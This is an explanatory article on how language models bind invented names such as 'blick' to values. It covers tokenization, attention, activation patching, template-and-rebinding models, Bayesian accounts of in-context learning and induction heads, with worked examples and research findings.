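# How language models use new variable names: stored patterns or learning in context

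## What happens when a prompt introduces a new name

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the prompt `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)`, such a model outputs 7. "Blick" is an invented word that probably never appeared as a name for anything in the text the model was trained on, so the link between "blick" and 7 exists only in the prompt. Researchers call this kind of link a binding. They call any change in a model's behaviour that comes from the prompt, without a change to the model itself, in-context learning, but they disagree about whether "learning" is the right word for a case like this one.

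Evaluators give models the same task as the "blick" prompt, but with a chain of assignments and filler text added. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reprints an example from RULER, a benchmark for long texts. It contains the line `VAR VYI = 71476`, then `VAR SJZ = VAR VYI`, and so on through five nonsense names, with filler about green grass and blue sky in between. The model has to list every variable that has the value 71476.

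### From the text to the answer

A model's input is a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed list. Many models get that list from byte pair encoding, a compression algorithm that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to language. The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text until the list reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. A tokenizer, the program that splits the text, might cut "blick" into "bl" and "ick", though the split varies between models.

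The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers fixed during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that today's language models build on, with embeddings of 512 numbers. Llama 2-7B, an open model that appears in several experiments below, has embeddings of 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the 7 in the prompt has the same embedding as a 7 anywhere else.

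The layers that follow add context. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole model at each position in the text. It begins as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. Each layer has two parts. Its feed-forward network, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Its attention heads move information between positions, and in models that generate text they move it only from earlier positions to later ones. Information about the 7 therefore can't reach the first "blick", which comes before it, so the binding has to form at the 7 or later.

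A head does its work with three vectors per position, which it computes from the residual stream by means of fixed matrices: a query, a key and a value. (This "value" is a technical term and has nothing to do with the value of a variable.) The head multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each position up to that point. It divides each product by the square root of d_k, the length of the keys, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by its share. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

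Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose an earlier layer has already added a trace of each name to the number that follows it, so that the vector at 7 also carries "blick" and the vector at 3 also carries "dorf". Let the keys have four entries: the first stands for "blick", the second for "dorf", the third for "assigned number", and the fourth is idle. At the end of `print(blick)` the query is (2, 0, 2, 0). If we leave all other positions aside, the head computes:

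| Position | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Share | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.88 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | (0, 1) |

The output is 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 1) = (0.88, 0.12). If the first entry favours the token "7" and the second favours "3", the head has moved the residual stream towards "7". After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its list. It then converts these scores into probabilities, and "7" has the highest probability. Real heads work with 64 or 128 numbers at a time, which rarely have such clear meanings.

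If the prompt ends in `print(dorf)` instead, the query becomes (0, 2, 2, 0), the two shares swap, and the answer is 3. The numbers in the matrices and embeddings are the model's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The queries, keys, shares (which the literature calls "attention weights") and residual streams are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. The binding of "blick" to 7 consists entirely of activations, so it disappears with the prompt.

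Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that a number's position also carries its variable's name. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on 17-line programs with lines such as `b = 8` and `q = b`. In the residual stream to the right of the equals sign, they found two separate sets of directions, one for the number and one for the variable's name. When they swapped just one set between two runs of the model, the swap had the predicted effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. However, the variables were single letters that the model had seen throughout training, so the experiment is evidence about binding but doesn't test new names.

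### Activation patching

Wu and colleagues' exchange is a form of activation patching, the method behind much of what researchers know about binding. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which looks like this for the running example:

1. Run the model on `blick = 9; dorf = 3; print(blick)` and save its activations.
2. Run it on `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)`, but overwrite one activation with the saved one, for instance the residual stream at the first number after the fifth layer.
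3. See whether the answer moves from 7 towards 9.
4. Repeat this for other layers and positions.

Researchers often report how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closes. If m is a measure of the answer, such as the logit of "9" minus the logit of "7", the score is (m of the patched run − m of the 7 run) / (m of the 9 run − m of the 7 run). A score of 0 means the patch did not change m, and a score of 1 means it closed the whole gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can fall outside this range, because a patch may overshoot or move m in the opposite direction.

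A large effect is good evidence that the patched activation carries something the answer depends on. A null result is harder to interpret, because a component can matter even when patching it changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, gives the rule that if the output stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else, but Heimersheim and Nanda's analysis shows how this rule can fail. If an answer requires two components together, restoring one of them in a run where both are faulty won't bring the answer back, though damaging either one in a normal run would show that it matters. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging one has no effect. Some models also have backup heads, which take over part of the work when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish between whether an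 activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour and whether it is necessary to maintain it.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two runs, so the choice of prompts limits what it can reveal. Changing 7 to 9 traces the path of the number. It does not detect whatever handles the equals sign or `print`, because that part of the computation is the same in both runs. Tracing the name would require a different pair, such as the original prompt and `dorf = 7; blick = 3; print(blick)`. Results may not extend beyond the kinds of prompt tested. They can also depend on details of method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that a different metric or a different way of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends combining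 patching with ablation (switching a component off), control patches of unrelated activations, and fresh families of prompts.

Patching can show where the model represents the 7 as it computes the answer, but it can't settle whether the model has learned anything in the process, which is a different kind of question.

### Four things that can be new

To say that a prompt contains something "new" can mean at least four things.

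| What may be new | In `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)` | A case where the answer is different |
|---|---|---|
| The string | New: "blick" is an invented word | `x = 7` |
| The token | Old: "bl" and "ick" are ordinary pieces | A token that never occurred in training |
| The pairing of name and value | New, in all likelihood | `pi = 3.14159` |
| The rule that relates the items | Old: code is full of assignments and `print` | Worked examples in which `print` gives the *other* variable's value |

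These kinds of novelty vary independently. The line `x = 48213` uses an old string, but the pairing of that string with that value is very likely new. A prompt about x and y could still require a rule that no programming language has. Much of the disagreement over new names comes from confusing one kind of novelty with another, most often a new string with a new token.

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* stresses that byte pair encoding can spell out an unlimited number of words from a fixed list of pieces, which is the reason for using it. "Blick" is new as a whole, but its parts have occurred in many other words and have well-trained embeddings. The model has to join these parts, because "blick" and "flick" could both end in the token "ick", and then only information from the preceding piece can distinguish the two names.

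In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested how Llama 2-7B treats invented words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping word beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They then used a simple classifier to tell the real words from the nonwords by the model's activations at the last token. The classifier did little better than chance in the first layers, but by layer 13 it was right 89% of the time. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete. They also took the vector at the last token of a real multi-token word and fed it to the model as a single input, with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from the best layers, the model spelled out the word in 64% of cases. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to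 repeat the word.

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results by an inner lexicon, in which the model gathers the pieces at the last token and retrieves the whole word from its feed-forward (MLP) layers. "Blick" would have no entry to retrieve. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, interpret the same model somewhat differently. They split ordinary words in two and compared the result with the model's representation of the unsplit word. "Po" and "or" combine well into "poor", but "err" and "or" combine badly into "error". When they copied the output of one early attention layer at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the result shifted from "error" towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the same patch closed 1%, while patching that layer's MLP output closed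 53%. Attention thus brings over a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the later one.

Busigin and Pinter also gradually increased the MLP's output from zero. The quality of the combined word rose smoothly, with no threshold, which they count as evidence against retrieval from a store of separate entries. If they are right, the same computation that combines "po" and "or" can combine "bl" and "ick" into a usable vector, whether or not the word exists. This is an extrapolation, since they tested only words that the tokenizer can also represent as a single token, but it fits the fact that models can handle nonsense names.

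A token can itself be new to a model. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often on different data, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how some tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary then occur rarely or never in the model's training. These are nicknamed "glitch tokens" because they can produce garbled output when they appear in a prompt. Unlike "blick", a token that never occurred in training is an unseen symbol, and its embedding carries no learned information.

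### The GPT-3 paper and the question it left open

The debate about new names goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers borrowed a task from research on how children acquire words. They gave the model the definition of a made-up word and asked it to use the word in a sentence. A human wrote the sentence for the first word, "whatpu", defined as "a small, furry animal native to Tanzania". GPT-3 then wrote sentences for five more words in a row, with no retries. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote about a narrator who got one from an uncle and loves to play it at home. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The past tense is plausible, though the sentence is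 slightly odd.

Five sentences are too few to measure this ability. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) gave the same prompts to two much smaller models, and one of them, OPT 1.3B, just repeated the definition of "farduddle". *WinoDict* (2022) measured the ability using questions about what a pronoun refers to, replacing a key word in each question with an invented word and supplying its definition. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM scored at least 18 points lower than on the original questions, and the smallest versions were close to guessing. When the prompt left out the definition, even the largest PaLM fell to chance. So these models used the definition, but they did better with words they had met in training.

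Brown and colleagues write in a footnote that their terms, including "in-context learning", "are intended to remain agnostic" on whether a model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training. Later in the paper they place tasks on a spectrum between the two. They say that translation must come from training, while defining nonsense words seems to them "especially likely to be learned de novo". They add that it is unclear how much even humans learn from scratch.

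Their remark about nonsense words looks weaker when we separate the kinds of novelty. The string "whatpu" is new, and so is its pairing with a furry animal, but the task was probably familiar, because dictionaries and schoolbooks are full of definitions followed by a sample sentence. Research on in-context learning in general is divided in the same way. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one line of work in which the model infers from the prompt which concept from its training applies, and another in which transformers fit linear functions they have never seen, about as accurately as the standard statistical method.

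A model's correct answer after seeing `blick = 7` can be interpreted in two ways. One is that training gave the model a general pattern for assignments, with open slots for the name and the value, and the prompt only fills them. The other is that the model picked up from the prompt that "blick" is 7, a fact that was nowhere in its weights, and used it to answer. On this view, the model has learned something, even if the learning lasts no longer than the prompt. Under both interpretations, the weights stay fixed and training made the correct answer possible.

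## A model built from stored templates and open slots

*Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, presents a working algorithm in which training gives a model patterns with open slots and a prompt then fills the slots. Swaminathan and colleagues call these patterns schemas or templates. They developed the algorithm for the clone-structured causal graph, a sequence model that is not a transformer and is much easier to read than one. The model's patterns and slots are entries in tables, so researchers can look up exactly what changes when a new symbol arrives.

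### Two tables and a set of slots

A clone-structured causal graph is a variant of the hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences. A hidden Markov model moves through a series of hidden states, each of which emits an observable symbol, and the next state depends only on the current one. Usually a state can emit several symbols with different probabilities. *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs* (Dedieu, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version in which each state emits only one symbol, though many states can share it. *Space is a latent sequence* (2022) calls the states that share a symbol its clones.

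Clones let the model tell contexts apart. In an example from Swaminathan and colleagues, "river bank resort" and "one bank robber" pass through different clones of "bank", so different words follow. Different contexts can also share a clone. If the training text contains "bread and butter" and "milk and honey", and both phrases pass through the same clone of "and", the model will also give some probability to "bread and honey", even though that phrase isn't in the training text.

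George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, proposed the full model as an account of how the hippocampus, a part of the brain, maps surroundings in which different places look the same. There the model also takes account of an agent's actions, such as a step to the left. For text the only action is to read the next token, and the probability of a sequence of tokens x₁, …, x_N is:

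P(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ P(z₁) P(x₁ | z₁) ∏ P(zₙ | zₙ₋₁) P(xₙ | zₙ)

The sum runs over every path z₁, …, z_N through the hidden states, and the product over the positions from 2 to N. Three things define the model:

- The transition table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state.
- The emission table has a row for every state and a column for every symbol. Each row contains a single 1, under the symbol that the state emits, and otherwise zeros.
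- The slots divide the states into groups. All states in a slot must emit the same symbol.

The transition table and the slots together form an empty template, and the emission table fills it. Rebinding changes only the emission table. Swaminathan and colleagues took the idea from *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (2023), which describes agents that reuse what they know of one environment in another. If a second room has the same layout but different colours, an agent can keep its map and relearn only which colour belongs where.

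### Reversing a list of new symbols

Suppose that training has taught the model the sequence `[ A B C D E ] [ E D C B A ]`. Each letter occurs twice, so it has two clones, one for the input list and one for the output list. The path through the hidden states looks like this:

[ → A₁ → B₁ → C₁ → D₁ → E₁ → ] → [ → E₂ → D₂ → C₂ → B₂ → A₂ → ]

A₁ and A₂ belong to one slot, B₁ and B₂ to another, and so on. The reversal lies entirely in the order of the states, and the letters are only what the states happen to emit. Now the model gets the prompt `[ K M N P R ] [`, with five letters that never occurred in training. Swaminathan and colleagues' algorithm, which they call fast rebinding, has five steps:

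1. Add a tiny number to every entry of the emission table (they used one millionth for lists) and rescale the rows. Otherwise K would have a probability of 0 in every state, and the model could not process the prompt at all.
2. At each position, ignore the actual token and compute from all the others which token the model predicts there.
3. Where the model gives the actual token a probability above a threshold (0.1 for lists), treat the states for that token as anchors, which stay unchanged.
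4. Where the model gives a different token a probability above the threshold, mark the states for that predicted token as candidates for rebinding, unless they or the position already serve as anchors.
5. Update the emission rows of these candidates only, and leave the transition table alone.

For the prompt above, the result is:

| Position | Token in the prompt | Predicted token | Consequence |
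|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [ | [ | Anchor |
| 2 | K | A | The slot of A now emits K |
| 3 | M | B | The slot of B now emits M |
| 4 | N | C | The slot of C now emits N |
| 5 | P | D | The slot of D now emits P |
| 6 | R | E | The slot of E now emits R |
| 7 | ] | ] | Anchor |
| 8 | [ | [ | Anchor |

The update in step 5 uses expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between two operations. It first estimates how likely the model is to be in each hidden state at each position, and then adjusts the table to fit these estimates. If γᵢ(n) is the estimated probability of state i at position n, the new entry for state i and symbol j is:

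(sum of γᵢ(n) over the marked positions where j occurs) / (sum of γᵢ(n) over all marked positions)

"Marked positions" are those that step 4 paired with state i. If all the probability for A₁ falls on the position of K, the entry for K becomes 1 and the others become 0.

To answer, the model finds the most likely path through the prompt, which ends at the second opening bracket, and follows the strongest transitions from there. They lead to E₂, D₂, C₂, B₂ and A₂, which now emit R, P, N, M and K. K appeared only in the prompt's input list, but A₂ can emit it because A₂ shares a slot with A₁ and changes along with it. Without shared slots, the model could not carry the new letters into the answer.

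`blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)` could work in the same way, if we treat "blick" as a single symbol. Suppose the model had a path for `x = 4; y = 9; print(x)` that ends in 4. Rebinding would put "blick" into the slot of x and 7 into the slot of 4, so the path would end in 7. "blick" and 7 would each be linked to their own slot, and the transition table would connect the slots, but neither table would contain an entry that links "blick" directly to 7.

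### The Bayesian account

Swaminathan and colleagues contrast their algorithm with an older explanation of in-context learning, from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). The paper describes a prompt containing the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the start of a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Xie and colleagues argue that biographies in the training data often move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and that the examples let the model infer that this pattern applies.

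In their mathematical model, every training document has a hidden "concept" θ, which determines the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. The prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

More examples shift the weight towards the right concept. If a rival concept makes each example half as likely as the right one does, its relative weight halves with every example and falls to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten. This is hard to prove because prompts don't look like training documents. A biography, for example, would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds, given enough examples, as long as each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps destroy. Their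 proof assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in the training data and that some hidden state can emit each token.

They also built a small artificial dataset, GINC, in which these assumptions hold. It has five concepts that share one vocabulary, and about 10 million tokens of training text. Each prompt contains between 0 and 64 complete examples, and the model must predict the last token of another. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 64 examples and 10 tokens per example, a 16-layer transformer was right 85% of the time, and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, 96%. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in the training data.

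The clone-structured graph gave similar results. Swaminathan and colleagues trained one with 50 clones per token, and its hidden states formed five clusters, one for each concept. With contexts of 8 or 10 tokens, its accuracy was at least 96.8%, whereas a graph with 10 clones per token reached about 70%. The clone-structured graph also failed on unseen concepts. Worked examples made little difference. With contexts of 10 tokens, the larger graph was right 97.5% of the time with no examples and 97.8% with 64. The few tokens of the unfinished example were enough to identify the concept, and every token had appeared in training, so no rebinding was needed. GINC therefore mainly measures whether a model can recognise a concept it learned in training.

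### New symbols in familiar operations

To test new symbols, Swaminathan and colleagues created a second dataset, LIALT, with 13 operations on lists and matrices, such as reversing a list, moving its elements one place forward or reading off the diagonal of a matrix. The training lists and matrices drew on 676 two-letter tokens. Each demonstration had an instruction, in one of five wordings, followed by ten worked examples. The test prompts used only new tokens. One set of 100 test prompts gave the model an instruction and a list or matrix to apply it to. A second set of 100 gave it a single worked example and another input, with no instruction, so it had to infer the operation.

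The number of clones made a large difference. Swaminathan and colleagues gave each token clones in proportion to the number of different contexts in which it occurred in training, and varied the proportion:

| Clones relative to contexts | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 54% | 49% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% |

These figures come from a single round of expectation-maximization. More rounds raised the last figure to 93% and left the 89% unchanged. The largest graph solved most of the 13 operations perfectly, but it scored only 17% with an instruction and 50% with an example on shifting the columns of a matrix.

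Some errors show that binding can succeed even when the model retrieves the wrong template or has learned a template incorrectly. For the instruction "flip the list" and the input `[ S E J ]`, the model gave `[ S S E E J J ]`. It had retrieved the template for doubling each element, but it had put the right symbols into the slots. In another case, it had to move the elements of `[ L N G X M T ]` one place forward and produced `[ T L N G X M T ]` because it had learned the template incorrectly.

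With a worked example and no instruction, the model has to choose a template and bind the symbols at the same time. Slides from the group's conference talk explain how, using the prompt `[ r t g o s k ] [ k s o g t r ] / [ x j d ]`. The brackets and the slash act as anchors. They rule out the template for returning the first element, in which a single symbol follows the list. Three templates remain, and in each of them the symbols of the first list can fill the slots. The templates then imply different second lists:

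- Reversal gives k s o g t r.
- A backward shift gives t g o s k r.
- A forward shift gives k r t g o s.

The first symbol, k, fits both reversal and the forward shift, but the second, s, fits only reversal. In the forward-shift template, the slot that took r from the first list receives s from the second, so its binding becomes uncertain. The slots in the reversal template get consistent evidence, so that template becomes the most probable.

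Retrieval alone can't identify the right template when a prompt uses unfamiliar symbols. Swaminathan and colleagues show how the model processes two prompts before rebinding, one for reversal and one for a forward shift. The anchors narrow the choice to the same three templates for both prompts, and the model's probabilities for the hidden states are also identical. It completes neither prompt correctly at this stage, but completes both after one round of rebinding. The paper doesn't give an accuracy for the whole test set without rebinding, but the failure follows almost directly from how the model works. An unfamiliar symbol is equally improbable in every state, so it can't favour one template over another.

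### Does this refute the Bayesian account?

Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over known concepts is enough for GINC but can't explain how a model handles new tokens. This is correct as a criticism of the mathematical model in Xie and colleagues' paper, in which each token must come from some hidden state. If no state can emit K, the prompt has a probability of 0 under every concept, so it can't favor one concept over another.

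This criticism is much less convincing against Bayesian explanations in general, because they can treat the binding as another unknown. A Bayesian model can infer which combination of template and binding produced the prompt. Fast rebinding already comes close to this, since it uses expectation-maximization to find emissions that make the prompt more probable. Xie and colleagues suggest something similar for concepts that did not occur in training. A model might separate a concept into semantics and syntax, and learn general operations, such as copying and reordering, that apply to new combinations. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in what they allow the model to infer from the prompt.

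The failure on unseen concepts may also have more to do with GINC than with language models in general, as training on only five concepts puts little pressure on a model to learn anything general. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. An ideal Bayesian predictor would track the probability of each hidden state after every token. The researchers could read these probabilities from the residual stream with a linear formula, and the best fits had an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When they overwrote this part of the residual stream with the probabilities for a different history, the models' predictions shifted to match.

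Large models can thus learn a process from the prompt that they probably did not encounter in training, although their predictions took between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens to settle. The rule was new, but the symbols were the familiar letters F, Q and V. The study supports a Bayesian account of how the models learn, at least for processes like these, which Balcells and colleagues selected partly because the models predicted them well. There is also evidence against this account. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites research in which language models violated the martingale property, a condition that Bayesian learners must meet when the order of the data carries no information.

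### Five new words

Swaminathan and colleagues also tested their algorithm on English, much as psychologists use invented words such as "dax" to test whether a child can pick up a word from a single encounter. They trained a clone-structured graph on a large collection of English texts, gave it a sentence containing a word absent from the training data, and asked it to fill a gap in a related sentence. After a prompt about not having found life on other "terras", for example, the model bound the word to clones of "planets" and could use it in a sentence about seven others that go around the sun.

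The paper presents only five such prompts, with no score on a larger set. The other four replace "warming" with "heating", "winners" with "victors", "bikes" with "cycles" and "artificial" with "AG". In each case the training data contained a word with almost the same use, and the new word took its place. The word "whatpu", which a GPT-3 prompt defines as a small, furry animal from Tanzania, would be harder. A graph might bind it to the clones of "hamster" and produce a grammatical sentence, but this would not preserve the information about Tanzania, because an existing slot can give a new word only the uses that the slot already has.

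### From the graph to transformers

Swaminathan and colleagues hypothesise that language models work in a similar way, but they did no experiments on transformers. They point out that both kinds of model get more accurate as they get larger, and that both fail on GINC's unseen concepts. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

Fast rebinding rewrites part of the graph's learned emission table for each prompt, whereas a transformer's weights stay fixed. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that a transformer could keep the bindings in its activations instead. They conjecture that its layers contain many templates that combine positions with content, and that the model compares these templates with different stretches of the prompt. The templates that best predict the prompt would then determine which content the model passes on. Since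 rebinding takes only a few small updates, successive layers could carry them out in turn.

Three of the same researchers worked on the closest test so far. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on random walks through rooms of 6 by 8 cells. Each room used four colours from a palette of 30. Every room had the same layout, so cells that shared a colour in one room also shared a colour in every other room, and only the choice of colours varied. A model that had stored the layout as a template would only need to work out which colour went into which slot.

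Accuracy in new rooms rose sharply with the number of training rooms. With more than 5,000, an ordinary transformer predicted almost perfectly in rooms it had never seen, with its weights fixed. Even the largest training set, with 10,000 rooms, covered only 1.52% of the possible ones, so the transformer can't have memorised them all. The template account predicts this behaviour. However, the colours were familiar, and only their assignment to places was new. The researchers also made the task easier by asking for the next colour's rank, from 1 to 4, among the colours met so far on the walk, instead of its name. This recoding makes different rooms look more alike, so part of the abstraction came from the researchers. The experiment also doesn't show what happens inside the transformer.

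More recently, Lehr, Penacchio and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences*, made the graph trainable together with a neural network and used it to recover maps from sequences of images. This makes the graph more useful, but it is not evidence that transformers contain anything like it.

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, used activation patching to look for a division between template and binding inside existing language models. In one experiment, the source prompt paired names with foods and the target prompt paired names with sports. When Kim copied the output of a late MLP layer from the source run into the target run, the model's predictions moved towards foods in every trial. In another, the source prompt paired Tim with basketball and the target prompt paired Tim with tennis. When Kim copied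 the entire residual stream at the final position, the model answered "basketball" in 62% of cases.

Kim interprets this as proof of two separable mechanisms, but the comparison is uneven, because a shift towards any food is easier to achieve than one exact answer. The residual stream also includes what the MLP layers have added to it, so the two patches don't isolate different parts of the model. Kim took the residual stream from layer 22 of a 24-layer model, where it may already contain the finished answer. If so, the patch transfers the word "basketball" and provides little evidence of how the model linked it to Tim. The names and sports were also familiar words. A model could even solve the task without any template for names and sports, by using induction heads, which find the earlier "Tim" and copy what came after it.

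## Copying what followed a name before

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that came after it. If a prompt contains "blick 7" and later "blick" again, the head raises the score of 7. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in very small transformers. Unlike the clone-structured graph, an induction head works without a stored sequence that resembles the prompt.

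### Two heads in two layers

A single attention layer can't find what followed a name earlier in the text, because the embedding of 7 doesn't indicate whether "blick" or "dorf" came before it. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined could copy only crudely. The models' attention heads promoted earlier tokens that, judging by the training data, could plausibly follow the current one. That doesn't help a model choose between 7 and 3 after an invented name.

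In models with two layers, a pair of heads solves the problem:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. It writes a record of the token it finds there into the residual stream.
2. An induction head in the second layer computes its query from the current token and its keys from these records. It attends to the position whose record matches the current token, and promotes the token at that position.

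Each key in an induction head describes the preceding token, so a match leads the head to the token that came next. If nothing matches, the head attends to the first position in the text and has little effect.

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of which words usually go together is useless. Two repetitions are enough to see how it works. Suppose the model has read `lamp seven moss cart lamp seven moss`:

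| Position | Token | Record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none |
| 2 | seven | lamp |
| 3 | moss | seven |
| 4 | cart | moss |
| 5 | lamp | cart |
| 6 | seven | lamp |
| 7 | moss | seven |

At position 7 the query stands for "moss". The only matching record is at position 4, so the head attends there and promotes "cart".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this test into a definition. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that came next the first time (prefix matching) and must raise that token's logit (copying). Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use this measure of prefix matching for a sequence of s random tokens that occurs twice:

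score = (1 / (s − 1)) × Σ A(s + i → i + 1)

Here A(p → q) is the share of attention that position p gives to position q, and the sum runs over i from 1 to s − 1. In the example above, s is 4, so the score averages the shares from position 5 to 2, 6 to 3 and 7 to 4.

Few heads meet both the matching and copying conditions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found 7 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but required only a matching score above 0.3. The copying condition matters, since *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) was worse at identifying the training examples that strengthen induction heads when it measured matching alone.

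### Equals signs, brackets and longer names

The prompt `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)` is harder than the random sequence because an equals sign follows the first "blick". At the second "blick", the simple circuit would therefore promote "=", which is wrong inside a `print` command. To predict 7, the model needs to have stored, at the position of 7, the name that came before the equals sign. Some of the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues trained developed a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably to allow matches of this kind. Wu and colleagues' finding that the vector after the equals sign carries the variable's name is also consistent with this explanation.

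The query has to change too. The answer comes after the closing bracket, so the query at that point must contain "blick" as well as the bracket. Olsson and colleagues report that more sophisticated induction heads rely on earlier heads to move information into both the query and the key. With both changes, the circuit can find the 7 and copy it. This explanation is a reconstruction from known parts, because neither paper traced a prompt with assignments.

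Some names span several tokens. If "blick" and "flick" share their last token, a head that matches only that token will match both names, so a longer match is needed to determine which value to copy. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some induction heads specialise in long prefixes and others in short ones, so heads that at first looked redundant do slightly different jobs. If a value spans several tokens, as 71476 does in many tokenizers, the model can copy it one token at a time, matching each copied token to find the next.

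Olsson and colleagues use the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* to show how induction heads can both improve and worsen predictions. Their tokenizer splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". Once a model has induction heads, it predicts "leys" much better, because the name has occurred before. But it gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" came before "Dursley" and the model therefore predicts a "D".

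Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues have since traced both steps in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). They split the model's activations into features, which are directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning. Their prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". One group of heads had marked the first "Sally" as following "Aunt". Other heads then attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". They matched more than the literal token, favouring names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts.

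With "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads used two matches in parallel. "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle feature matched its counterpart. This is messier than the two-layer circuit, which is consistent with the claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to get their result. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so they suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending.

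### How strong is the evidence that these heads matter?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size, and they studied 34 models over the course of training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to roughly 0.4 nats, which means that the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th one. Induction heads appeared in the same period, but one-layer models developed neither these heads nor the jump in in-context learning.

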